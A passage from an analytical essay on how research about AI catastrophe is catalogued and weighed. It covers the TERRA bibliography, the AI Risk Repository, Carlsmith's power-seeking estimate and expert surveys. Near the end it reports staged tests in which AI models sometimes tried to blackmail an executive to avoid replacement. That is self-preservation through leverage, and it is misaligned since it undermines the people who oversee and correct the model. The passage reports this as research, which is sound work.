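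Both trends could be real, even among relevant papers. TERRA's fitted curve gives about 100 relevant publications for 2010, ten times as many as Jehn and colleagues found. At 23% a year, their count would have grown from 10 to about 43 by 2017, an increase of 33. If the number of other papers in TERRA, about 90 in 2010, had fallen by more than 33 over the same period, TERRA's total would have fallen while research that used the newer terms quadrupled.

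A later version of TERRA seems the simplest explanation, though the different search phrases probably also contributed. Someone could check by downloading TERRA's current bibliography and plotting the relevant papers by year alongside Jehn and colleagues' published data.

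## Research outside the journals and the evidence base on AI catastrophe

Many researchers on AI risk publish outside journals, in grey literature such as institute reports and forum posts. Preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review, are a borderline case, and studies differ in how they treat them. TERRA can't show how much work is missing from the journals, because it searches only Scopus. Shackelford and colleagues noted that Scopus leaves out many books and popular texts on existential risk, such as Martin Rees's *Our Final Century*. They advised using TERRA alongside other bibliographies.

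Sundaram and Mani wrote that much of the field's output is in reports, on forums or in Google Documents that researchers share with each other, but they called this observation anecdotal. Jehn and colleagues thought the tendency was especially strong in technical research on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work). Researchers often post this work on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion website, and scholarly search engines don't index it. Jehn and colleagues wanted more of it to reach journals, or at least preprint servers.

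Their evidence was a count from *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), in which Kirchner, Smith and colleagues gathered alignment research from several kinds of media and analysed it by computer to find subfields. They collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, a large preprint server, so papers made up about a quarter of those two groups. But they also listed 4,621 other arXiv papers on AI, apparently selected with a classifier. If those count as alignment research, papers outnumber posts by about five to two.

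Jehn and colleagues took the study to show that only a small fraction of this research appears in academic channels. It is weak evidence for that, because some arXiv papers later pass peer review and a forum post can be anything from a short question to a long report. The numbers are also four years old. Volunteers at StampyAI maintain the software that collects a successor to the dataset, so someone could repeat the count.

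In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers but left out forums and most preprints, so their review can't establish the overall balance of AI safety research. They searched Scopus and Web of Science up to 1 November 2023 for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added 117. They then removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't express a clear need for safe AI or applied only to one narrow use.

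Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search was almost the reverse of TERRA's, since it required words about AI and safety but not about catastrophe. It could find a technical study of a robot that games its reward, which TERRA would miss. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data, such as classifiers that perform badly after training on mislabelled examples. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including whether an AI system would let people correct it. They concluded that AI safety covers many ordinary engineering problems and that people shouldn't equate it with existential risk.

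That is a fair description of peer-reviewed work, but it partly reflects the search terms. "Robust" is a standard word in statistics, and the omitted forums are central to some of the communities most concerned about extinction.

The AI Risk Repository, a database run from MIT and the University of Queensland, gives a better clue about the balance. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, looked for documents that classify the risks from AI. The March 2026 version covers 74 documents: 25 peer-reviewed articles, 26 preprints, 15 reports and 8 conference papers. Even if all the conference papers were peer-reviewed, someone who read only peer-reviewed work would have seen just 33 of the 74, or 45%.

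This figure covers one kind of document, and many of the risks it includes, such as biased decisions, are far from catastrophic. Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus and seven preprint servers but no forums, so they may have undercounted informal work.

### From a bibliography to a "Doomsday Database"

Even with a complete list of documents, a government would not know how likely an AI catastrophe is. Shackelford and colleagues imagined a "Doomsday Database" that would hold all the available evidence on the probability and impact of each type of risk. People could use it to decide which risks to tackle first, and might also find that two risks threaten the same system, such as food supplies, and that it makes sense to manage them together. The team admitted that it was hard to see how to get from a crowdsourced bibliography to such a database, and kept separate databases for topics such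 as AI as the fallback.

Their model was Conservation Evidence, a project building a database of how well every conservation action works. It shows that researchers can attempt synthesis on this scale, but its evidence differs from the evidence on global catastrophes. Conservationists can put nest boxes in one wood and none in another, count the birds and repeat the test elsewhere. The worst global catastrophes have never happened, so researchers cannot get their probabilities from past events, according to a summary of Seth Baum's work by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

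A closer equivalent for AI would collect tests of safety measures, such as how often a given measure stops a system from gaming its reward. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the AI Risk Repository, also has a database of measures against AI risks. In its guidance, the Initiative tells AI assistants to keep these measures separate from evidence that the measures work.

### Recording and judging one estimate

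After screening, someone has to extract each claim, judge its quality, combine it with others and keep it up to date. Details are easily lost during extraction. For example, Joseph Carlsmith wrote a report on power-seeking AI, meaning AI that tries to gain influence or resources that people don't want it to have. Jehn and colleagues described the report as giving a 5% probability that AI will extinguish humanity, but Carlsmith's estimate was for an existential catastrophe by 2070 in which humanity permanently loses power, and people might survive that. Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. A database entry would need to include these details.

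The original 5% comes from multiplying six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

1. By 2070, people can build powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals, at a feasible cost: 65%.
2. They have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build such systems with the right goals than with wrong goals that still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems with wrong goals seek power in ways that do enormous damage: 65%.
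5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%. A reader who changes only the third figure, to 10%, gets 1.3%. A database that stored only the final numbers would not show that the two estimates differ because of the third figure.

A database that recorded the steps could also include philosophical arguments, which Shackelford and colleagues counted as evidence because they can support decisions. Goertzel, for example, thought that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had confused a possible AI disaster with a likely one. An argument can't be averaged with its rebuttal, but the database could attach Goertzel's objection to the steps it would affect, probably the third to the fifth, and readers could decide how far to lower their estimates for those steps.

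The next step is to judge the quality of the estimate. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood*, found no single best method for estimating existential risks. They were more concerned that researchers still often cite figures from poor applications of a method when better ones exist. A database that copied every published number would keep the poor estimates in circulation.

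Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They compared the methods by their rigour, how well they handle uncertainty, whether researchers with limited resources can use them, and how useful the results are for communication and policy. An AI database could record the method behind each estimate and rate it on the same criteria. At least two people should rate each method, because TERRA's volunteers often disagreed even about relevance, which is simpler to judge.

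Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied that better analyses would need large investments. In a further reply, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but thought the field could easily improve on both. They may well be right about some simple improvements, such as recording what an estimate refers to and by what date, which takes very little effort.

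### Combining the estimates

Baum also argued that a probability of catastrophe means little unless one specifies how severe the catastrophe is. This matters when comparing estimates for AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. On average, the panel gave the highest probability of catastrophe to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons development. For comparison, Saeri and colleagues cited the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters estimated the chance of human extinction from AI.

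| Who made the estimate | Probability | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, original figure | About 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 |
| Tournament forecasters | About 3% | Human extinction from AI | This century |
| Saeri and colleagues' panel | 21.5% | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from AI with dangerous capabilities | 2025–2030, with no extra safety measures |

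These three numbers average about 10%, but the average is meaningless because the definitions of catastrophe differ. The panel would count a $150 billion financial loss with no deaths as a catastrophe, while TERRA's threshold is about 10 million deaths.

Answers within the survey are no easier to combine. The panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophe, even if governments and companies took practical measures against them. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. But they aren't independent, and some of the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues noted that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The combined chance implied by the panel's beliefs could therefore be far below 71%.

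The survey's 95% confidence interval for the 21.5% estimate, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, and the real risk could lie well outside it. Experts in a Delphi survey see one another's answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 272 people who reached the same view separately. Saeri and colleagues wrote that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They used 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks, and warned that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across it.

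The public summary of the survey relies more on that level. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Its call for stronger safety measures may be right, but it is based on opinions about events with no track record, and a larger panel wouldn't change that.

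There is still a good case for collecting such estimates. Governments have to make decisions about AI anyway, and a published guess is easier to criticise than an unstated one. A list would show which estimates share a source and where people disagree. Researchers could also check some of the panel's forecasts after 2030, which might help them decide whose judgement to trust on longer-term questions. Shackelford and colleagues wanted their database to record people's collective understanding of existential risk as well as evidence in the narrow sense. That would be useful as long as the database marked which entries were opinions.

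### What the AI Risk Repository collects

The AI Risk Repository is much less ambitious than a Doomsday Database. Its 1,725 entries are categories of risk that other people have proposed, such as an AI system leaking private information. Slattery and colleagues sorted them by cause, including whether a human or an AI system was responsible, and by seven areas of harm. These areas range from discrimination to AI safety failures, so most of the repository has a wider scope than TERRA.

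Their search in April 2024, together with citation checks and expert suggestions, produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened them with ASReview, a program that learns from each decision and puts the papers most likely to be relevant first. They left 9,343 records unread because the program's rankings suggested that few relevant ones remained.

Slattery and colleagues planned to stop screening only when several conditions held, including that they had seen 50 irrelevant records in a row and that four papers they already knew to be important had all appeared. Three of the four appeared, but the other was several thousand places down the queue. They attributed this to a bug and switched to another model, which ranked the missing paper within the first two records. Without known papers to check against, the reviewers could have stopped too early without noticing.

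Of the first 43 documents that met the criteria, 21 came from the database search, 13 from citations and 9 from experts. All 31 later additions came from recommendations. TERRA relies on repeated keyword searches, so a version of it for AI risk would probably also need citation checks and recommendations.

The Repository does not record how strong the evidence for each risk is. Slattery and colleagues said they could not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. A risk may appear in many frameworks because many people copied it from the same source. The welfare of AI systems appears in only 3% of the frameworks but may still be important.

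In the Delphi survey, experts later rated the Repository's 24 narrower categories for likelihood and severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative sensibly keeps these ratings separate from its lists of predicted risks and reported incidents, which makes it harder to mistake a forecast for something that has happened. But this arrangement doesn't include grading the work behind each claim, a step that Beard, Rowe and Fox wanted researchers to take more seriously.

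### Keeping the evidence up to date

*shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an index compiled by hand and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes existing maps of alignment research as "mostly too old to guide you". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced in December 2025 that the AI Risk Repository had added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories. Slattery and colleagues review suggestions twice a year and have promised to say on the website if the updates stop. A similar notice would help users of TERRA, who can't easily tell how current it is.

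Hadshar's 2023 review found no actual examples of power-seeking AI, according to Jehn and colleagues. Hadshar concluded that people should be less confident that power-seeking AI is an existential risk but should still be concerned. A finding like this should be cited with its date, because even if it was right at the time, a single new example could make it outdated.

In June 2025, Anthropic reported on staged tests in which AI models had access to a fictional company's email. Models from several developers sometimes tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Whether this counts as power-seeking is debatable, since the researchers designed the situation to leave the models few other options. But anyone who now repeats Hadshar's finding should at least mention such tests.

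An example of this kind bears most directly on the fourth of Carlsmith's six steps, that some systems with wrong goals will seek power in very damaging ways. Raising the probability of that step from 65% to 80% changes the overall probability from about 5% to 6%, and even certainty would raise it only to 8%. The example would have a larger effect if it also changed someone's view of the third step, about how hard it is to give AI the right goals.

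Language models could take over some of the screening that updates require. Shackelford and colleagues cited evidence that older text-mining methods reduce screening work by 30–70%. A language model with the same recall as TERRA's high-recall classifier and twice the precision would have cut the number of publications people had to read in 2018 from 1,258 to about 630.

A good test of this would use abstracts that several volunteers had already labelled, and report recall for AI separately. It should also include forum posts and institute reports, since a model that works well on abstracts might do worse on those.

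Wider searches might bring a bigger gain. If a language model did most of the reading, the number of irrelevant results would matter less, so CSER could search directly for AI terms. CSER would still have to decide whether to include technical safety research that never mentions catastrophe, which TERRA's current criteria exclude.
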